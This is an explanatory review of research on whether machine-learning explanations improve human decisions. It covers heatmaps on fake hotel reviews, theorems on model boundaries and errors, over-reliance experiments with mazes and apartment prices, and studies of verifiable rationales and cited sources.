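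*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any human using only the rules and games against itself. In the standard theory, it learned almost nothing, since the rules already determine the best moves. This odd result comes from assuming an observer who can work out all the consequences of the rules at once. Similarly, an X-ray may determine the diagnosis, but the doctor still has to find the evidence in it, so a program that does some of this work provides information the doctor can use.

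Both papers study what machine-learning systems can extract from data, and neither tested explanations on people. They show that an explanation can be redundant in theory but still useful in practice. Experiments are still needed to measure how useful it is.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their framework to two earlier experiments with very different results. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the rest. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

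| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of the most influential words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without help, people were barely more accurate than a coin flip, while the model was right 87% of the time. In the reanalysis, heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 over the model's answer alone and examples raised it by 0.08, which are large effects for explanations. Unaided judgments contained only about a fifth of the information that an ideal reader could extract from the reviews, so they could improve a lot.

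However, Lai and Tan also gave one group heatmaps that highlighted words at random. These raised accuracy by 0.07, although they contained no information about either the model or the review. The likely reason is that any heatmap made people more willing to accept the model's answer. Participants followed it 73.4% of the time with random heatmaps and 78.7% of the time with real ones. Someone who followed an 87% accurate model on 78.7% of reviews, with no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, would score

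0.87 × 78.7% + 0.13 × 21.3% ≈ 71.2%

The group with real heatmaps scored 72.5%. Following a good model more often can therefore account for almost all of their accuracy, even if they learned nothing from the highlighted words.

The accuracy statement worked at least as well as the heatmap and is much easier to produce. But people did not respond to it very sensibly either. When Lai and Tan falsely described the model as 50% accurate, people still followed its advice more than when they saw no accuracy figure. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed the effect.

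### Sentiment, where there was little to add

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. Adding explanations to the model's answer and confidence changed people's accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. One type of explanation, which highlighted the evidence for both possible answers, made people slightly worse at judging the beer reviews.

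Some of these explanations were informative by themselves. For the book reviews, highlighting the evidence for the model's preferred answer gave an ideal decider about half of the available value. But people can already tell whether a review is positive, so they had mostly got the same information by reading it. Almost none of the explanations could add anything to their unaided decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that a small pilot without explanations would have been enough to predict this result.

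That is plausible, but the calculation came years after the results were known, and two experiments are weak evidence for a forecasting method. A measure of how much information people lack also cannot explain why the random heatmaps, which are noise, produced most of the gain in the hotel experiment.

The benchmarks are also less certain than the theorem. Almost every review is unique, so an "ideal" decider fitted directly to the data would memorize the answers. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman sorted similar reviews into clusters and calculated how well an ideal decider could do if it knew only a review's cluster. The participants had read the full text, which may contain clues that the clusters lose. The researchers acknowledge that, with clustering, the benchmark is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on what people can achieve.

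### An audit with a simulated auditor

For their last demonstration, they trained two small language models, one on toxic online comments and the other on harmless ones. An auditor sees a prompt and the text one of the models produced, and has to say whether that model learned from toxic comments. The explanation lists one to five internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the model, each with a short description of the kind of text that triggers it.

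The "human" decisions in this audit came from a language model, Qwen3-14B, which answered yes or no with and without the list of features. It had also written the feature descriptions. One or two features did not improve its accuracy, while three, four and five improved it by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. An ideal decider would have got nearly all the available information from the first three, so Qwen3-14B left most of it unused. We don't know whether a human auditor would do better or worse.

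The audit also differs from the biopsy in what the human wants to learn, and this matters for the theorem. The doctor uses a fixed model to learn about the patient, while the auditor wants to learn about the model itself. Someone who does not know which model wrote a text cannot calculate that model's internal activity from the text. In such an audit, an explanation that reports this activity can contain evidence available nowhere else, so even an ideal decider could gain from it.

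## Knowing what the model does and knowing whether it is right

A lender who applies the one-line loan rule by hand can predict its answers without knowing whether they are right. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate these two kinds of knowledge. They argue that people can learn only about the model from an explanation alone, and that they must already know something about the task to learn whether the model is right.

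### Two lines on a chart

In an invented example, each loan applicant is a point on a chart, with credit score on the horizontal axis and the percentage of monthly income that the instalment takes on the vertical axis. Borrowers repay if their credit score is at least 600 plus 4 points for every percent of income that the instalment takes. On the chart, this rule is a line that slants to the right as it rises, and the borrowers who repay are on the line or to the right of it. The line is the task boundary, which gives the true answer for each input.

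The model approves everyone with a score of at least 640 and refuses everyone else, so its line, the model boundary, is vertical. The two lines cross where the instalment takes 10% of income. The wedge between them above that point contains people whom the model approves but who will default, and the wedge below it contains people whom the model refuses but who would have repaid. Together, the wedges make up the model error, the inputs on which the model's answer differs from the truth.

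| Applicant | Credit score | Instalment as a share of income | Score needed to repay | True outcome | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 20% | 680 | Repays | Approve |
| B | 660 | 20% | 680 | Defaults | Approve (error) |
| C | 630 | 5% | 620 | Repays | Refuse (error) |
| D | 600 | 5% | 620 | Defaults | Refuse |

In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the correct answer. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and found that every measure of understanding concerned the correct answer (the task boundary), the model's answer (the model boundary) or whether the model was wrong (the model error). For example, asking people to guess the model's answer tests their knowledge of the model boundary, while the accuracy of their own decisions tests their knowledge of the task boundary.

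### Why an explanation cannot reveal errors by itself

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all come from the model. For applicant B, a counterfactual explanation might be "with a credit score below 640, the model would have refused the loan". A loan officer can learn from this where the vertical line is. But the explanation would be just as true if the slanted line were somewhere else and B were a safe borrower, so it does not help the officer see that the approval is a mistake.

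Chen, Feng and colleagues prove two theorems about this. If people cannot see the model's answer, an explanation can help them predict it. If they can see the answer, the explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the task boundary or the model error any further. The second theorem has four premises:

- The explanation comes only from the model, and not from true outcomes.
- The case is new, so it played no part in training the model.
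- The model's answer is the best it can give, meaning that the model contains no information that could improve it.
- The person has no relevant knowledge of the task.

Under these premises, complementary performance is impossible. The paper's example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in a text the model labelled "sports". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with "sports", and can use this to predict the model's next answer. But it cannot tell whether the label is correct, so the best it can do is accept every answer.

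The ideal decision-maker in the value-of-information argument also gained nothing from explanations, but for the opposite reason: they already knew how inputs relate to outcomes. Explanations can therefore help only people who know something about the task but not everything.

The second theorem is about whether an answer is right, not how likely it is to be right. SHAP scores and the baseline add up to the model's output, so the alien could use them to work out that the model gave "sports" a probability of 51% for one text and 99% for another. If these figures are reliable, the alien should still accept both labels, since each is more likely right than wrong, but it could instead send the first text to somebody who can read.

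The first theorem describes what people could learn, but many learn less. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 people in much the same position as the alien. They saw artificial curves with some parts highlighted and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each curve in Class A or Class B, first in 20 practice rounds with feedback and then in 20 without. Even when the highlighting was completely accurate, only some of them did much better than chance. Their predictions were less accurate when the highlighting overlapped with only 70% or 55% of the part that mattered. Some people who predicted the AI well still described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

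### Models that can improve their own answers

The assumption that a model has given its best answer is reasonable for a fixed formula but often false for language models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 models to reconsider their answers without giving them new information. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics problems, correcting 381 answers and changing 44 correct ones to wrong ones. The model must have contained information that it did not use in its first answers.

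Revision can also lower accuracy. It did so for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on the mathematics problems and 9 of 26 on problems about cause and effect. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), telling five models whether their first answer was right improved their accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points over unaided reflection. But the models often kept answers they had been confident about, even when told these were wrong.

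A model's internal activity can also contain a better answer than the one it gives. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes simple classifiers that use this activity to choose an answer, often more accurately than the model does. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An explanation based on such activity could give the user information about the correct answer that is missing from the model's own answer. However, researchers have to train these classifiers on questions with known answers, so the extra accuracy does not come from the model alone.

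The theorem therefore does not rule out that a language model's explanation could help someone who knows nothing about the task. But if an explanation contains information that would improve the answer, it is usually better to have the system revise the answer before anyone sees it. Once the system has done this as well as it can, the theorem's premise holds again. Reasoning models already do some, but not all, of this revising before they answer. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still gained 11.2 points by reconsidering its answers about cause and effect.

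The theorems also cover only classification. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas of a model boundary and model error need substantial further work before they apply to generated text. A long answer can contain both correct and incorrect sentences.

### A heatmap on the wrong organ

Suppose a model reports cancer on a prostate scan, and a heatmap shows that it relied on the area around the bladder. The doctor may not know whether the patient has cancer, but knows enough anatomy to see that the model relied on the wrong area. This gives the doctor a reason to doubt the model's answer, which neither the heatmap nor the knowledge of anatomy would give alone.

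Chen, Feng and colleagues call this kind of task knowledge "intuition" and distinguish two forms. Intuition about relevance concerns which information should matter, such as the prostate and not the bladder. Intuition about mechanism concerns how that information should matter. For example, a doctor who knows that tumours tend to look dark would object if the model counted a dark patch in the prostate as evidence against a tumour.

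A bad reason does not prove the answer is wrong, since the patient with the marked bladder may still have cancer. The doctor has learned only that the model's answer is weaker evidence than it seemed, and must now examine the scan without relying on that answer. An explanation is most useful here to a doctor who can read scans, the same skill Avery needed after rejecting the AI's image labels.

Intuitions can also be wrong. In the research on fake hotel reviews, models treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake, though most readers would dismiss it as irrelevant. But the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a review are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood, so they may name only the city. Chen, Feng and colleagues use the word as an example both of a signal people should distrust and of one they could learn from. A reader who sees only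 the highlighted word cannot tell whether to distrust it or learn from it.

The proposed remedy is to include information about the truth in the explanation, such as a note that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. The theorem does not apply to such a note because it does not come from the model alone, and even the alien could use it.

### Removing and contradicting intuitions

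To see how intuitions affect people's response to explanations, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked 242 online participants whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and a level of education. Some described people in their twenties with a master's degree, and others people in their late forties with only a middle school education. A simulated AI gave an answer and highlighted either age or education as the reason.

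To keep 106 participants from using their intuitions, the researchers relabelled the facts "feature A" and "feature B" and changed their scales. These participants agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real labels. This fits the theory, since people with no basis for judging an answer can do no better than accept it. However, a table in the paper's appendix lists agreement rates of 39% to 49% for the group with relabelled facts on every type of profile. Those rates average about 45%, which would reverse the result, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

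The other results come from 70 participants who saw the real labels and believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more.

| The AI's answer and explanation | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|
| Expected answer, education highlighted | 90.71% |
| Expected answer, age highlighted | 83.57% |
| Unexpected answer, age highlighted | 25.00% |
| Unexpected answer, education highlighted | 22.14% |

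The first two rows are the most informative because the AI's answers were the same in both. Highlighting the less plausible fact lowered agreement by about seven points (p = .017), so the explanation itself affected people's decisions. The much lower figures in the other rows are not evidence of this, because the AI predicted a low income for the graduate or a high one for the older person, and participants could have rejected that answer without looking at the explanation.

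Chen, Feng and colleagues state that these experiments do not directly test their theorems. The results are about agreement, not accuracy, so they show that intuitions affect how people respond to explanations, but not that intuitions help people find real errors.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The strongest evidence that people can understand a model and still miss its mistakes comes from four experiments with 3,800 participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The simplest model used only two of them:

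price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only the price it produced. Two more groups used a model based on all eight facts, one with its formula shown and one without. On ordinary apartments, the two models gave the same prices after rounding, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

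In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's real price. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula. Participants could have improved their estimates by following the model more closely, because its estimates were on average better than their own.

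The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model valued it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not (p = .003). For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing a formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

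A second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw any model, and the harmful effect of the formula disappeared. The effect returned in the fourth experiment, but not among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

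The formula describes the model boundary completely, and most people also know that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. These two facts are enough to reveal the mistake. The researchers used the same reasoning to choose the unusual apartments, starting from the large coefficient for bathrooms. Participants could have done the same, but seeing the formula made them less likely to correct the price. The theorems of Chen, Feng and colleagues assume that people use all the information they have, so they do not predict failures like this one.

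These experiments covered only laypeople, one kind of model and one task. Participants may also have distrusted the simple model because it did not use six facts they could see, not knowing that adding those facts would hardly have improved it.

### Guessing the AI's answer and judging the food

If knowledge of the model does not reliably help people decide, tests of that knowledge may favour the wrong explanations. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined this with 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given level. One type of explanation showed four pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized.

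In one experiment, 183 people had to guess the AI's answer from the explanation. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them had the AI's recommendation to help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people guessing the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
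| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

The guessing test showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations, but people who made real decisions recovered from the AI's errors much more often when they saw similar meals, even though they preferred the other explanation. Neither the guessing test nor the decision-makers' stated preferences would have given a developer reason to expect that similar meals would help more with errors.

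One of the AI's mistakes illustrates why the pictures could help. The AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its explanation showed four plates of similar food. Anyone who recognized the churros could see the mistake without knowing their fat content. As with the misplaced heatmap, viewers could see from the explanation what the model had done, but they needed their own knowledge to recognize that it was wrong.

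Explanations also helped overall in this experiment. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. But only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, so the size of the gain from adding explanations is uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that guessing the AI's answer takes more effort than making a decision. People cannot guess the answer without studying the explanation, but they can make a decision by accepting the recommendation and ignoring everything else. When 11 more people made decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the guessing task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, much like cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice.

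### How people decide to overrule the AI

Thinking aloud can nevertheless reveal how people combine their own knowledge with an explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recorded 26 people thinking aloud as they judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession a short biography described. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone and later saw the same cases with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right on ten of the 16.

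Participants overruled the AI for three main reasons. Some already had a strong view of the answer. One participant ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver, knowing that drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others disagreed with how the AI had used a particular fact, such as giving too little weight to age. The third reason was evidence that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case, such as mistakes on similar people.

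Participants who had only a weak opinion about the answer looked for problems in the explanation. If they found none, or could not understand the explanation, they tended to accept the AI's answer. One participant who knew little about an occupation studied the feature scores for a long time, found nothing unbelievable in them, and followed the AI.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on professions |
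|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| The AI's answer and feature scores from LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| The AI's answer and two similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| (The AI by itself) | 62.5% | 62.5% |

When people saw similar cases, they did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. Feature scores made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong about a profession and the person had first answered correctly, the person's final answer was right 75.0% of the time with similar cases and 41.2% of the time with feature scores.

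This result is consistent with the theorem because participants saw the true answer to each similar case as well as the AI's. They could therefore see where the AI had gone wrong, which they could not have learned from an account of the model alone. They did not simply copy the true answers, since that would have given an accuracy of only 63% on income and 60% on professions.

The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. They also saw every case twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement over their unaided decisions, but it cannot explain why similar cases worked better than feature scores. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with similar cases, but they would have scored 62.5% by accepting every AI answer.

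## Explanations that let a person check the answer

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and marks the route. Anyone can trace the route and see whether it crosses a wall, even without knowing how the AI found it. The one-line loan rule gave the lender no way to check the model's answer, because it showed only what that answer would be.

Fok and Weld think this difference accounts for most of the conflicting results about explanations. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than working out the answer unaided. The explanation need not be faithful to how the AI reached its answer, since a marked route is just as easy to check even if the AI found the exit another way.

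### Hard to solve, easy to check

Fok and Weld compare such explanations to certificates in computer science. For example, a school might want to fit 50 exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. There are about 7 × 10²³ ways to assign the slots, and no known method finds a suitable one quickly in every case. But anyone can check a finished timetable by confirming that exams with a student in common are in different slots. The timetable is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes it easy to confirm that a solution exists. Computer scientists call the hardest problems of this kind NP-complete. With a problem like this, a person can quickly check the answer even if the AI needed a long search to find it.

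Often, a person can use an explanation to check that a solution exists, but not that none exists. The AI can show that a maze has a way out by marking a route, but it has no route to mark if it says that there is no way out. One route that goes through a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out, just as one timetable with a clash does not prove that every timetable has one.

Psychologists had a similar idea about groups. A member who has solved a maths puzzle can usually win over the others, because they recognize the solution once they see it. According to Laughlin and Adamopoulos, whom Fok and Weld cite, this requires four things. The group must share a system of concepts, such as algebra, and have enough information to reach a solution. The members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognize a solution, and the member who solved it must have the ability, motivation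 and time to demonstrate it. Questions of taste or value do not meet these conditions.

To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments on AI-advised decisions.

| Tasks and explanations | Results | Can people verify the answer? | Complementary performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly feature attributions, for tasks such as lending, bail and spotting fake reviews | 21 | No | No |
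| Highlighted words for sentiment, rationales for logic questions, similar pictures for image labels | 3 | No | Yes, but also without the explanation |
| Rationales for trivia and other questions, marked routes for mazes | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Fok and Weld mark the three results in the middle row with a star. In those experiments, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either people or the AI working alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

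The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allow verification themselves, after the results were public and without a separate test of verifiability. All five successes come from mazes and question answering, and in two of them people could interact with the AI. These tasks may differ from lending and bail in other ways that affect the results.

### One hundred mazes

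An invented example shows how much a quick check can help. An AI names the exit for each of 100 mazes and gets 80 right. A person working alone takes 10 minutes per maze and gets 90% right. Checking a marked route takes 1 minute and always shows whether the AI is right.

| Strategy | Right answers | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 80 | 0 |
| Solve every maze | 90 | 1,000 |
| Check every route, then solve the mazes the AI got wrong | 98 | 300 |

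Checking all the routes takes 100 minutes and exposes 20 errors. The person then spends 200 minutes solving those mazes and gets 18 right. This is complementary performance, even though the AI is less accurate than the person. Without the marked routes, the person could check an exit only by solving the maze, so they would have to choose between the first two strategies.

Let *s* be the time it takes to solve a maze, *c* the time it takes to check a route, and *p* the AI's accuracy. Checking first takes an average of *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s* per maze, which is less than *s* whenever

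*c* < *p* × *s*

Here, checking saves time if it takes less than 8 minutes. If the mazes were simple enough to solve in one minute, checking would have to take less than 48 seconds. An explanation can therefore fail to save time because it is slow to read or because the task is easy.

Accepting an answer takes no time, so even a quick check is worthwhile only if its benefit justifies the time it takes. In the example, 300 minutes of work produce 18 more right answers than accepting everything. Someone paid one cent per right answer would earn an extra 18 cents for those five hours, or an extra $9 at 50 cents per answer.

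### Whether checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) applies this reasoning to over-reliance. Other researchers had blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh, often unconsciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when the effort does not seem worthwhile. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

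They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Participants practised with feedback before the test.

Highlighting the AI's route did not clearly change over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in 50 by 50 mazes it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Another group saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and had to follow it step by step. In the medium and large mazes, this group accepted more wrong answers than people who saw highlighted routes. They did no better than people who saw no explanation.

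The easier it was to see a mistake, the less often people accepted it. When the route turned blue after passing through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. People could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving one with both the answer and an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the point at which the two options seemed equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

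These results support the idea that effort matters, but the theory does not specify how hard a task must be before an explanation helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a benefit in the medium mazes but did not find one. The explanations were also ideal, because the route shown went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right. A real system can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound, and even a careful reader may find no error in it.

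### Visual puzzles and logic questions

A highlighted route lies on the maze, so the reader can compare the two at a glance. Explanations in words vary more in how easy they are to compare with the problem. Cohen and colleagues tested such explanations on visual puzzles and logic questions.

Each visual puzzle shows eight patterns that follow a hidden rule, and the task is to pick the missing ninth from eight options. In one experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap.

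The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. The explanations did not help students catch the AI's errors either. When the AI was wrong and a student's first answer had differed from it, students were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation.

In another experiment, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either a rationale, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option. The AI's answer improved accuracy substantially, but none of the additions produced a significant further gain. Error recovery was highest with the probabilities, though the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). With groups this small, the experiment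 could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers also chose the ten puzzles separately for each form of AI support, to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some groups may have had harder puzzles than others.

The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw written rationales from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. The rationales also worked better than expert-written explanations or the model's stated probabilities.

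Students given these rationales correctly answered only 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, although this was the highest error recovery of any group. When the AI was right, they answered correctly about 89% of the time, calculated from the equation for team accuracy. Their overall accuracy was higher than the AI's 60%, but there was no group without AI, so nobody knows whether they did better than students working alone would have. Each of the four groups again had only 20 students.

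Cohen and colleagues suggest that the contrast arose partly because readers can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but have to turn a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes first. The two experiments also used different models and explanations. The researchers asked for an explanation of only the chosen answer for the puzzles, but for a sentence or two about each of the four options for the logic questions, which could have helped students notice a better option. They conclude only that the value of each kind of support depends on the task.

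Fok and Weld classified the rationales for similar questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as explanations that do not allow verification. The LSAT result is hard to reconcile with that classification. Either the newer rationales are easier to check, or the classification was too strict. A recovery rate below 50% suggests that checking the newer rationales is still difficult.

### Help without verification

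Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let a person verify the answer. A person can learn something from how well the explanation fits the facts of the case and the AI's answer. For example, someone short of time might compare the facts the AI treated as important with those they consider important themselves. A poor match makes the AI less likely to be right but doesn't prove it wrong. Even a general statement of the AI's accuracy can be useful if it helps people decide when to rely on their own knowledge instead.

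Suppose the routes marked on the mazes are too faint to trace, but a person can look at each for a minute and sort them into 60 that seem sound and 40 that seem doubtful. The AI is right on 57 of the sound-looking ones and 23 of the doubtful ones. A person who accepts the 60 and solves the 40 gets 57 + 36 = 93 right in 500 minutes, without having verified any answer. Accepting everything would get 80 right, and solving everything would get 90.

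Fok and Weld partly allow for such cases by treating verification as a matter of degree. They expect a route with only 90% of its length marked would still help. They also accept that a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of a scan should raise concern, but think explanations seldom reveal such obvious faults.

The objection holds against the strict version of the thesis. In the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, people who saw similar past cases did better than they or the AI did alone, even though the true answer in one person's case does not establish the answer in another's. The thesis still holds if verification includes any evidence that an answer is more or less likely to be right, but then it amounts to little more than the claim that useful explanations are informative.

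Some of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman count any improvement in decisions, while Fok and Weld are mainly concerned with complementary performance. The heatmaps on hotel reviews improved people's accuracy but left it well below the model's, so that result does not contradict Fok and Weld. Their thesis is most useful for prompting designers to ask whether a reader could check an answer in less time than it takes to produce one.

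### Which decisions allow checking

Whether an explanation lets a person check an answer depends on the question as much as on the form of the explanation. Fok and Weld give two examples that both use highlighted text. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a passage praising the special effects. The reader still has to read the rest of the review, which ends with the reviewer calling the film terrible.

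Many office tasks resemble the Einstein example. If an AI flags an invoice as a duplicate, an accountant can compare the two invoices. A radiologist can look at the spot where an AI reports a tumour, though the image may not settle the diagnosis. A report of no tumour is harder to check, because the radiologist has to search the whole image.

Forecasts of what a person will do cannot be checked this way. When a judge decides on bail, nobody can look up whether the defendant will commit another offence, and no explanation can point to the answer. The child-protection specialist can confirm that the four earlier referrals concern this family, but that verifies an input to the risk score, not the forecast. Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out whether the forecast was right, as when a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid.

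Many of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's list involve forecasting outcomes such as reoffending, loan defaults and share prices. Those failures may therefore reflect the tasks more than the quality of the explanations. Fok and Weld conclude that, for most decisions, no method of explanation can make verification easy.

Chance also makes it harder to judge whether someone used the advice well. Suppose a lender follows an AI's advice to approve two identical loan applications, and one borrower defaults. By the usual definition, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, despite having no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew at the time. For a forecast, the system's record on similar cases is more direct evidence of this than an account of its reasoning.

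### Cited sources

People can check the answers to factual questions, and many chatbots now provide links for this purpose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight two-option questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly.

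| What came with the answer | Agreement with correct answers | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Sources improved both rates, while explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in error recovery. Even the best result was only slightly better than a coin flip, partly because the questions were so misleading.

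Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on each question. Most of them still accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate. After clicking, a reader still has to find the relevant passage and see that it contradicts the answer.

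Sometimes an explanation contains enough information for a person to check the answer without a source. Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. When an explanation contradicted itself like this, error recovery was 30.3%, compared with 16.7% for consistent explanations of wrong answers. But only three questions had such contradictions, so something else about those questions could have caused the difference.

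Links can also make an answer seem reliable to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated the answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and hovering over a citation number to see the link's address counted as a check.

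*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from those that make it look more authoritative. A link can help people verify an answer if they follow it, but it can also make the answer look more authoritative if they don't. People who can check an answer don't always do so. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants accepted a chatbot's answers even though fact-checking tools were available, and others asked the chatbot itself to confirm them.

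Showing people selected evidence instead of the whole source saves them effort, but may leave out something important. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers about documents: the full document, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation by a language model. The explanation made people accept more answers and detect fewer errors. For answers that combined information from several places, such as summaries, people were most accurate with the full document, though the difference may be due to chance.

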